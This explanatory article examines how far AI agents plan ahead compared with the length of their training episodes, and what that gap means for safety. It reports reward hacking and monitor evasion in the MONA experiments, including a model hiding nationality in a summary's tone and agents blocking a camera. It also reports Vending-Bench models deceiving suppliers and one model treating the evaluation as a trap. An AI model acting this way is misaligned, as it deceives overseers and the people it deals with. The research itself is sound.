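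This works only if the judge's forecast includes the whole five-point effect. If the judge doesn't recognise that a decision matters, more episodes won't help, and if it prefers the worse option, the policy learns the wrong choice 25 times as fast. Dense scores extend the credit horizon only as far as the judge or critic can predict. They help most with mistakes an expert could recognise within days, such as choosing the wrong dataset, and least when the only way to learn what works is to see how projects end.

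Training also makes the judge's forecasts less reliable over time. It favours whatever earns a high score, including actions that the judge overrates, so those actions become more common in the agent's attempts. Developers can detect this by comparing the scores with final verdicts and then retrain the judge, but each comparison takes another two weeks.

With a fixed amount of compute, developers must therefore choose between running more attempts to completion and learning more from each one. Zhang found no paper that systematically compares the two, but expects detailed credit assignment to become the better use of compute as tasks get longer.

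## Can an agent plan further ahead than its training episodes?

An agent can plan further ahead than its training episodes if its foresight comes from something other than the rewards it received in them. Pretraining on human text is probably the most important source. Developers can also reward an agent based on an estimate of what would have happened after the time limit, select among many agents by their later results, or score each action by someone else's forecast of its effects. An agent shaped in these ways may work out distant consequences itself, or it may only follow rules that happen to lead to good long-term results.

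### Planning learned from human text

The length of a pretraining text doesn't limit how far ahead the plans in it reach. A few hundred words can describe a plan that spans decades, such as a mortgage or the planting of a forest. The model in the greenhouse example learned from such text, so it could plan for the harvest before any reinforcement learning.

Models can also plan without writing the plan down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for internal representations of a future word that cause the model to write that word and also shape the words before it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", but only because the word after that is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 chose "an" more than 80% of the time when it was correct, while the two smallest versions always chose "a". Switching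 off the features for the planned word made the model worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them fixed many of its errors.

These silent plans reach only a word or two ahead. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom chose the earlier words in the line to lead up to it. Earlier work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did, so the limit may depend on the model. Still, an agent that plans two weeks ahead probably does most of its planning in writing, in its reasoning or its notes.

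### Does outcome training add abilities or favour existing ones?

If pretraining supplies the planning, reinforcement learning may only make the model use it more often. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. Training seemed to make solutions the models could already produce more likely, except for some rare ones, which became less likely.

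*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by mixing two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original version wrote each answer, but wherever the trained version preferred a different next token, about 4% of the time, the mixture used the trained version's token. First-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained version's 19.3%. Just forcing the original version to begin with "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2%. So the original version could write most of a correct answer itself once a few tokens were chosen for it. The choice of tokens still mattered, because using the original version's own top choice at the same kind of position gave only 14.7%.

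Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) measured planning separately from execution in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*. They had another model check whether each solution to a mathematics problem contained all the essential steps and whether it carried them out correctly. Even a model with half a billion parameters found a valid approach to most problems. GRPO mainly improved execution, with a smaller effect on planning. The plans averaged only three or four steps, so the result may not hold for projects where the plan is the hard part.

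Other researchers find that training does add abilities. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a version of pass@k that also measures whether the reasoning is correct, and argues that training promotes correct reasoning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build reasoning paths it did not have before.

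The evidence closest to long tasks comes from *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), in which Zhai, Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depends on what the first finds, the original model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts, and the model trained with GRPO solved 81. A model trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions solved 73.

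The net gain of four questions is small, with five added by GRPO and one lost. A question that the original model solves in 1% of attempts would go unsolved in 64 attempts about half the time. Zhai and colleagues also found that the improvement came less from what the agent chose to search for than from how it used the information it retrieved, which is a useful skill but not longer planning.

The two sides may be describing models at different starting points. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems within that range did not improve pass@128. Training the model this way on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve occasionally, improved pass@128 on those problems and on problems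 with 15 to 20. In a separate test, the model learned to solve problems in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, only if simple examples of that setting made up about 1% of its pretraining data; 0.1% was too little.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how much GRPO depends on a model's occasional success. Three small models learned almost perfectly to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and to add 3 to the first digit. They were then tested on 150 tasks that combined two to four such operations, and none solved any task in 64 attempts at each. After GRPO, two models still solved none, but the third averaged 48%. It had solved 6 of the 2,000 training tasks at least once before GRPO began. When Qu first gave the models 100 worked examples of combined operations, GRPO improved all three, in one case from 6% to 45%.

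A model may be able to estimate delays, put tasks in order and check results without ever combining these skills into a two-week plan. Developers would then need to supply examples of such plans. If the model sometimes makes and follows a two-week plan, training on much shorter episodes could make it do so more often, provided planning also helps on the shorter tasks.

This agent does plan further ahead than its episodes last, as long as its forecasts affect its choices. An agent that writes a 14-day schedule because project documents usually contain one, and then ignores it, just copies the format of a plan.

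### Value estimates that continue past a time limit

Developers often stop an episode before the task is over, for example to restart a robot in a new position and collect more varied experience. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that if the task has no natural time limit, the learner shouldn't treat this stop as the end. It should add the value it predicts for the last situation, which is called bootstrapping. For a method that learns values one step at a time, the training target is

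$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ends} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

Here r is the reward for the step and v̂(s′) is the predicted value of the next situation. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Every move subtracts 1 from the reward, γ is 0.99, and each episode starts in a random cell and stops after three steps. A cell next to the large reward is worth 50 − 1 = 49. With bootstrapping, a cell two moves away is worth 0.99 × 49 − 1 = 47.5.

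If the learner instead treats the time limit as the end, one update in three for that cell includes no future value. Its value is then 2/3 × 47.5 − 1/3 = 31.3. Repeating the two calculations gives the value of cells further out:

| Moves from the large reward | Time limit treated as the end | With bootstrapping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 44.6 |
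| 5 | 6.9 | 43.1 |

A cell next to the small reward is worth 19 to an agent that goes for that reward. The agent heads for whichever reward is closer unless it uses bootstrapping, in which case it always heads for the large one, even from cells where no three-step episode could reach it. It learns to do this by combining separate episodes. One episode starts beside the large reward and finds it, and another ends in that starting cell and uses the value already learned there. This works only if the starting positions are varied enough.

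Pardo and colleagues used bootstrapping to train a simulated one-legged robot on episodes of 200 steps, about a second and a half. It learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. Another robot, which knew how much time was left and was trained for the fixed period only, threw itself forward just before the end to gain distance and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits in simulated walking and running.

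With γ at 0.99, the hopping agent's horizon is about 100 steps by the 1/(1 − γ) rule, which is shorter than its training episodes. It can hop indefinitely without planning two hours ahead because each good landing prepares the next jump. The grid agent does pursue a reward beyond its episode length, but it looks up a stored value for each move without planning the route. If we moved the large reward, the agent would keep walking to the old corner until further training corrected the values.

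Bootstrapping could also correct the research agent's choice of dataset under a cap of 2,000 turns. In the earlier example, attempts with the good dataset always hit the cap and scored zero, which gave that choice an advantage of −0.15. If a critic correctly predicted at the cap that 60% of those attempts would have passed, the advantage would return to +0.15. But the critic would have to learn this from attempts that ran longer or started late in the project.

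### Selection across episodes

Selection among agents can favour behaviour that increases later reward even when each agent's own training ignores the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with the earlier give-or-take dilemma. In their version, taking raises the present reward by half a point and lowers the next one by a full point, and simple policy-gradient agents with γ = 0 learn to take.

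They then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many agents learn in parallel, and after a set number of steps the loop replaces the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, the agents now often gave up the present reward for the sake of the next one, even though nothing in their individual training had changed.

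The interval between comparisons explains part of this, because agents that gave in earlier steps come to the comparison with more reward. But giving also emerged when the loop compared the agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues suspect the same cause as in Q-learning, where an agent's current gift tends to coincide with the reward from its previous one. In control experiments, each mechanism could produce giving without the other.

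These agents can't have planned anything, because each one observes nothing about its situation and its policy is a single number that sets the probability of taking. Selection made some numbers more common than others.

The researchers largely prevented the effect by rotating agents through different copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one agent's actions went to another agent. This remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where a recommender trained with the outer loop became more accurate sooner but also changed users' interests more, which can make their clicks easier to predict.

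A language model can get better at actual planning when each version is trained on selected outputs from the previous one. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) simulated a cycle in which people publish a model's useful answers and developers train the next version on them. A 4-billion-parameter model attempted 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains. A program kept the shortest correct plan for each task, and the model was trained on those plans. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many tasks in two of the domains and five times as many in the third.

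In Blocksworld, where the model rearranges stacks of blocks, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, and the fifth generation found many of up to 35. These longer plans don't necessarily require more foresight, since the model can put every block on the table and then rebuild the stacks. The threefold gain in Sokoban is better evidence of foresight, because a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good. However, the model trained on its own solutions to the same tasks it was solving, so some of the higher total may come from remembering earlier successes.

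Corrêa and colleagues prove that this cycle is a form of policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward, even though nobody specifies the reward explicitly. Outside the laboratory, this implicit reward could depend on what happens over a long period. For example, if people publish code that a model wrote only after it has run well for months, later versions of the model learn from consequences that appeared long after the original conversation ended.

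### An overseer who looks ahead

MONA, the safety method that rewards each step by an overseer's forecast, is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train the agent to choose the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's judgement of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the rewards from all later steps. MONA leaves them out to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want.

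In a programming experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The model earned reward for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write very simple tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on the training reward but higher on a separate set of good tests.

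In another test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score stayed the same, at about the highest level possible without using nationality.

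The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. Agents trained over a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for a double reward. With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon did the task as intended. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons were still short enough to prevent cheating.

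The approval has to be based on predicting an action's results rather than observing them. In the loan test, the researchers also tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The agent then learned to pass the nationality to that copy, and the cheating returned.

A MONA agent's training therefore rewards long-range plans only as far as the overseer can see their value. For example, Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo its move 37, which surprised expert players. Poor forecasts by the overseer can also make an agent ineffective. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), the best agent with a learned overseer avoided the observed cheating but reached only 11.9% on the intended behaviour, far below the result with ideal approval.

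The agent in the grid only acts as if it looked ahead, since the approval already reflects the overseer's foresight. A language model might learn to predict what the overseer will approve of, which itself requires some forecasting. It also keeps whatever planning ability it gained in pretraining, though MONA removes the incentive to use that ability for schemes that earn reward in later steps.

### Revising rewards after the episode

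Developers can also extend the objective horizon by changing an episode's reward as its later consequences become known. Suppose an agent spends an hour writing a script. The developers immediately score the attempt with their best guess so that training can continue. If the script corrupts a database five weeks later, they lower the score and train on the stored attempt again. The episode still lasts an hour, but the objective horizon is now at least five weeks. Developers might do this because it would make agents better at long-range work, and the short episodes would still take little compute to run.

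The late corrections would be noisy, however. If one way of writing scripts leads to failure 4% of the time and another 6%, detecting the difference would take about 1,900 scripts by the earlier rule of 16σ²/d². The corrections would also apply to attempts by an older version of the agent, whose choices the current version may no longer make. Because this method uses real outcomes, it can also reward harmful long-term schemes that nobody notices, which MONA is designed to avoid.

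An agent trained this way might learn only good habits, such as checking its inputs and making backups, and so act as if it planned for the coming weeks. Habits are not enough when the right choice depends on the future of a particular project, such as whether its data will grow tenfold next month. In those cases, revised rewards would favour agents that forecast what will happen and act on the forecast, which a pretrained language model may already be able to do.

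## How can an agent's effective planning horizon be measured?

The most direct way to measure how far ahead an agent plans is to change something in its future and check whether its present choices change. If an agent prepares on day 1 for a need on day 5 but not for the same need on day 10, its effective planning horizon in that task is between four and nine days. It is easier to record how long an agent keeps working or how hard a task it can finish, but both also depend on persistence and the ability to correct mistakes.

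### Persistence without foresight

Training can make an agent more persistent without making it look much further ahead. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, taught an 8-billion-parameter model to operate a computer by typing commands. The model imitated about 59,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model, without any reinforcement learning. The researchers trained four versions on the same recordings and changed only how much of each recording the model saw. Each version then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks:

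| Tokens kept per recording | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes with no error on the way | Successes after an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 17 | 61 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 25 | 72 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 29 | 82 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 27 | 83 |

Most of the additional successes were recoveries from errors. In one task, the agent has to modernise an old Fortran program that always fails to build at first. The version with the shortest recordings succeeded in 2 of 8 attempts, and the version with the longest succeeded in 7. Short recordings often end before anything has gone wrong, so they contain few examples of repairs.

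The same persistence hurt performance on tasks the model could already solve after shorter training. The 8,000-token version passed a web-scraping task in all eight attempts, but the 16,000-token version passed it in five. It often wrote a working program, noticed a minor formatting issue, and then either kept correcting it or broke the program. On a text-editor task, successes fell from five to three while the average run grew from 13 turns to 23. A difference of two successes in eight attempts could be chance, but between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, 11 tasks improved and 13 got worse, which left the total almost unchanged.

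Anticipating an error is closer to planning than recovering from one, which an agent can do one turn at a time by reading the message and trying something else. Dang and colleagues checked successful runs on 36 tasks by hand to see whether the agent had avoided the main pitfall or fallen into it and recovered. From the shortest recordings to the longest, the number of avoided pitfalls rose from 42 to 54 and the number of recoveries from 27 to 42, so the share avoided fell from 61% to 56%. Even when an agent avoided a pitfall, it may only have recognised a familiar problem.

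### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI performance on long tasks is the time horizon published by METR, the nonprofit evaluator. It is a measure of difficulty. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, most of them in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a fitted curve relates the agent's chance of success to the human time t:

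$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the agent would pass a quarter of the tasks that take a person 36 hours.

A 12-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works or how far ahead it looks. Agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people. METR's example of a typical task of several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. The agent has to remember what it has tried, but it can choose each fix by looking at the current problem. Conversely, a person might need only 20 minutes to choose a mortgage, a decision that depends on the next 30 years.

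The figures have risen quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could complete nearly all of METR's tasks. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects of several weeks.

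METR updated its time horizon chart in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. Cotra gives a slower long-run rate of a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 to 2025. The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on these. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful.

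The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%, but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single figure, but even a perfectly measured time horizon would measure task difficulty, not how far ahead an agent plans.

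### Paying now for a later gain

We can measure an agent's foresight by offering it the chance to give up a reward now for a larger one later, then lengthening the delay until it declines. Psychologists have long used this idea with animals. In a procedure that James Mazur described in 1987, a pigeon chooses between a small portion of food after a short delay and a larger portion after a longer one. The longer delay grows each time the pigeon picks the larger portion and shrinks each time it picks the smaller one, until the pigeon picks the two about equally often.

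The pigeon's limit reflects both foresight and impatience, because a bird that expects the larger portion may still prefer to eat now. The research agent receives its only reward on day 14, so a gain on day 10 is worth as much as an equal gain on day 3. If the agent accepts the early gain and refuses the late one, impatience for reward is unlikely to be the reason.

The agent might still have a good reason to refuse, since preparing for day 10 is riskier than preparing for day 3 if the project could change direction in between. The test therefore has to keep the probability and size of the gain the same at every delay.

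### A test for the research agent

Suppose that on day 1 the research agent finds a notice that a server with the raw data will shut down that night. Anyone can copy the files until then, which takes three hours. The agent already has a cleaned version of the data, which is enough for most of the project. But according to the project schedule, one later step needs the raw data, and without a copy the agent would lose two days rebuilding it. The testers place that step on day 2, 4, 7 or 13 in different runs.

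In the control runs, the notice, the server and the schedule are the same except for one word: the later step needs the cleaned data. Copying is now a waste of three hours. An agent that treats the notice as an instruction will copy the files in both versions, as will one that habitually saves any data about to disappear. Only an agent whose choice depends on the later step will copy more often when that step needs the raw data. Invented results might look like this:

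| Delay from day 1 to the step | Copies when raw data are needed | Copies in the control | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| 3 days | 85% | 20% | 65 points |
| 6 days | 55% | 20% | 35 points |
| 12 days | 25% | 20% | 5 points |

We could define the effective planning horizon as the delay at which the difference has fallen to half its initial size, which is six days here. Using half is a convention, as with the half-life of a discount factor. Nearly all of the 25% at 12 days is habit or obedience, which we would mistake for a little foresight without the control.

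This test takes much less time than training on two-week episodes because the agent decides on day 1, so the testers can stop each run that evening. By the earlier rule of 4/d² episodes, detecting a difference of 35 points takes about 33 one-day runs, while detecting a difference of 5 points takes 1,600. If every run starts from the same saved state, as in the restored-state comparisons used for credit assignment, earlier events can't explain the difference.

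One such choice isn't enough to establish a horizon. An agent may have learned to keep raw data from the many engineers who have written about losing theirs. It would then do well here but fail in a less familiar case, such as one where it should test a piece of equipment early because the only technician leaves on day 8. The testers also need to vary days and turns separately. Six days waiting for one experiment may contain 20 turns, while six days of programming may contain 900, and an agent might plan across the first gap but not the second.

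Stopping the test on day 1 also leaves memory untested, and a long plan requires memory as well as foresight. An agent may copy the files on day 1 and forget them by day 7. Only longer runs can detect this, and they test memory and foresight together.

### A simulated year in business

The original Vending-Bench, published in 2025 by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, is a long simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine. The model finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In some runs, every model they tested failed by misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders or getting stuck in long digressions from which it rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with when the model's context window filled up.

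In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor to Vending-Bench, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year. Only the final bank balance counts, so the reward is terminal. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, so early choices matter later. For example, an agent that finds a second supplier in March can keep selling when the first one closes in June.

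In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which earned less than its predecessor, Opus 5 ($11,182). The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. All three newly tested models also deceived suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 invented price histories and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. In *Vending-Bench Arena*, where several models run machines at the same location, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5.

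A low balance need not mean a short horizon. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet. It bargained weakly and missed the wholesale discount because it placed only small orders. It also recognised the test, recalled details from the paper about it, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. An agent that distrusts every supplier might order small amounts even after planning carefully for the coming months. The same suspicion would distort the raw-data test, since an agent that expects the run to stop tonight has no reason to prepare for day 7.

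A high balance also doesn't necessarily show that a model plans far ahead, because much of the business can run on a simple rule, such as ordering 50 cans whenever fewer than 20 are left. Laidlaw and colleagues' search-depth measure H could in principle show how much look-ahead the simulation requires, but not how much a particular model uses.

Orders near the end of the year are a better test, because unsold stock adds nothing to the final balance. If deliveries take five days and a batch takes 20 days to sell, an agent that looks ahead will place its last full order about 25 days before the end. Testers could save the simulation on day 320 and run copies from there, some ending on day 365 and others on day 400. The first day on which the copies' orders differ would show how long before the end of the year it starts to affect the agent's choices. An agent that follows the restocking rule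 would order the same amounts until the last day.

### Looking inside the network

Behavioural tests can't easily distinguish a forecast from a rule that produces the same behaviour. Researchers with access to the network's internals can look for a representation of a future event, then alter it and check whether the present action changes. Altering the representation is essential because a network may contain information about the future that it never uses.

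The clearest early case is from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner, Shreyas Kapur and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. They ran it without the usual search through possible moves, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. In positions with one clearly best line, a simple probe (a small model trained to read a network's internal activity) predicted the network's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. To test for a causal role, they replaced the activity at single squares with activity from a slightly altered position. Replacing it at the square where that later move would land disturbed the choice of the first move unusually strongly.

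Diogo Cruz extended this work in 2025 and found that the network uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. The distance varied greatly between positions, so an agent may have no single planning horizon, even within one game.

Experiments on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, suggest that reinforcement learning can produce planning. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play it without giving the network any search procedure. The network solved more levels when it had extra computing steps before its first move, as we would expect if it were planning. In 2024, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network had learned to gain such time by walking in circles before difficult moves. They also trained probes to predict its future actions, and could control what it did next by using the probes to change its internal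 state.

Thomas Bush and colleagues followed in 2025 with probes that read, for each square, the direction in which the agent would later push a box off it. When they wrote a different route into the network, the agent often took it. These plans have no fixed number of steps and can cover a box's whole path to its target, in levels whose solutions may take dozens of moves. Later in 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network builds these paths. It extends them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and retracts them when they meet an obstacle.

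The best-known example in language models comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit", seven words ahead, before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model ended the line with "habit", and when they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to that word. Hanna and Ameisen mostly found plans of only a word or two in open models, so seven words may be unusual.

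These experiments show that trained networks can plan and that researchers can test for planning causally. The tests work because researchers know the possible future events in advance, such as the squares of a board or the words that complete a rhyme, but they have no such list for a research project. The experiments also cover much shorter distances, since seven words are fewer than about ten tokens and the research agent writes 2 million.

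### Plans in the agent's own notes

Developers can alter a plan in an agent's written notes without access to the network's internals. Suppose the agent's notes on day 3 schedule a large validation run for day 9. The developers save the agent's state, make copies, and change the run's date to day 12 in half of them. If the agent's work over the following days is the same in both halves, the written plan was not guiding that work.

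The agent will probably start the run on whichever date is in its notes, but this is weak evidence of planning, since following a note for today takes no foresight. Its preparations are better evidence. If the agent reserves computers on day 7 when the run is due on day 9, and on day 10 when it is due on day 12, the plan influences its choices two days in advance. Preparations made further ahead would show a longer horizon. If the preparations don't shift with the date, the agent could still be planning, because it may keep part of its plan in its reasoning or inside the network.

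No published method yet measures how many days away a consequence can be and still influence an agent during an episode that lasts for days. Developers also lack a comparison that isolates the effect of training, which would require three copies of one model: one with no further training, one trained on one-day projects, and one trained on two-week projects with a single reward at the end. If all three stopped copying the raw data at the same delay, the longer episodes would not have lengthened the horizon, even if the third copy had become much better at finishing its projects.

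## What does the gap mean for the safety of agents trained on long tasks?

If training scores an agent within a week, the agent has no direct incentive to pursue goals that take years. This makes the agent less likely to seek power for long-term ends of its own. But it may have picked up long-range goals elsewhere, and a week is long enough to do serious harm. The argument also depends on the length of training episodes, which developers disclose only in part.

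### How long are training episodes in practice?

Documented episodes range from single answers to several hours of work. Zhang puts answers to hard competition mathematics problems at 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens, and finds that agents' episodes routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000. Some technical reports from 2026 include measurements taken during training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers a family of open-source models. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Tencent to operate a computer by typing commands. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's models to build whole software projects from written descriptions.

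| Training | Length of an episode |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics, from Zhang | about 23,000 tokens on average, in one answer |
| *K2-Horizon*, tool use | 18,300 tokens and 19 turns on average |
| *K2-Horizon*, web search | 62,000 tokens on average |
| Software engineering, from Zhang | 131,000 tokens and 64 turns on average |
| Terminal tasks, from Yang and colleagues | up to 300 tool calls or more |
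| Software projects, from Wang and colleagues | 1.9 hours on average, with hundreds of interactions |

The agent reads much of this text rather than writing it. In *K2-Horizon*'s search episodes, about 84% of the tokens are tool output, and the model writes only about 10,000.

The 1.9-hour average is for a model with 122 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and attempted each task 16 times. For 61% of the tasks, the slowest attempt took four hours or more, and many of these attempts reached the time limit. Each attempt gets one score. If time runs out, an evaluator usually scores the work done so far, so a slow but good approach can still earn credit, unlike in the earlier example with a cap of 2,000 turns.

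The Qwen 3.8 run had 48 training steps of 512 attempts each. It took 75 hours and raised the pass rate on a benchmark from 52.5% to 58.5%. If attempts lasted two weeks instead of about four hours, and the total time grew in proportion, the same run would take nearly nine months.

An episode can now run longer than the model's context window, the amount of text it can attend to at once. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) have the model write a summary when the window is nearly full, then continue from the summary and its last two turns. It can do this three times per attempt, which makes room for up to four times as much text. The final reward trains the summaries along with the rest of the work. With the same model doing the work, success on software repairs ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% depending on which model wrote the summaries.

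A summary is an early decision whose value shows only later, so credit from the final reward must extend back past it. Li and colleagues set γ to 1 and raise λ with the length of the response. The final score then keeps about half its direct weight at the start of the response, compared with almost none at the common setting of λ = 0.95. Developers used this method to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes similar training at the software company Cursor for coding tasks that take hundreds of actions.

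An episode can also outlast the version of the model that began it. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a long task pauses when training updates the model and resumes under the new version. In *Iris* (2026), a single attempt by a search agent can combine parts written by different versions, and the training method corrects for the mismatch. If the research agent were trained this way, the version that picked a dataset on day 1 might be many updates older than the one that submitted the findings. The credit for that choice would depend on how well several versions continued the work.

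Some techniques for keeping hardware busy favour short attempts. Yang and colleagues start more attempts than they need and cancel the slowest ones. The system in *TeleChat to Xing4* can discard attempts that began under too old a version of the model, along with all other attempts at the same task. Both practices probably remove long attempts more often than short ones, so slow strategies may be underrepresented in training even when they work.

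The companies with the strongest models publish less. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) presents the company's first model trained to work across several context windows, over millions of tokens in one task. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported internal runs of more than 24 hours but gave no details of the workloads. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted actions by a model trained for long-running work, which may last "hours, days, or even weeks", but does not report the length of the model's training episodes. How long a model can work is weak evidence of how long its training episodes were, because a model can keep working for much longer than it did in training.

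### Shah's argument from short episodes

Rohin Shah, who heads alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind, treats the length of training episodes as a reason for optimism. Shah was speaking personally in an interview that Wiblin recorded in December 2025 and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in June 2026. The argument has four steps:

1. Inaccurate feedback could easily train a model to deceive people.
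2. Developers won't train on year-long episodes. They may train on episodes of "a week or a month at most".
3. A model trained this way should learn to get a high score within that time, by cheating if it can.
4. Taking over the world makes sense only as a means to a much more ambitious and longer-range goal.

Shah concludes that we shouldn't expect power-seeking by default. But deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and Shah knows of no argument that rules this out.

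The second step is a forecast. In the interview transcript, Shah is guessing about future training, though Wiblin's written summary makes it sound like current practice: "for now, we're running it over a week at most". The documented episodes are far shorter than a week, which fits the forecast, but they can't show what the leading companies do in private.
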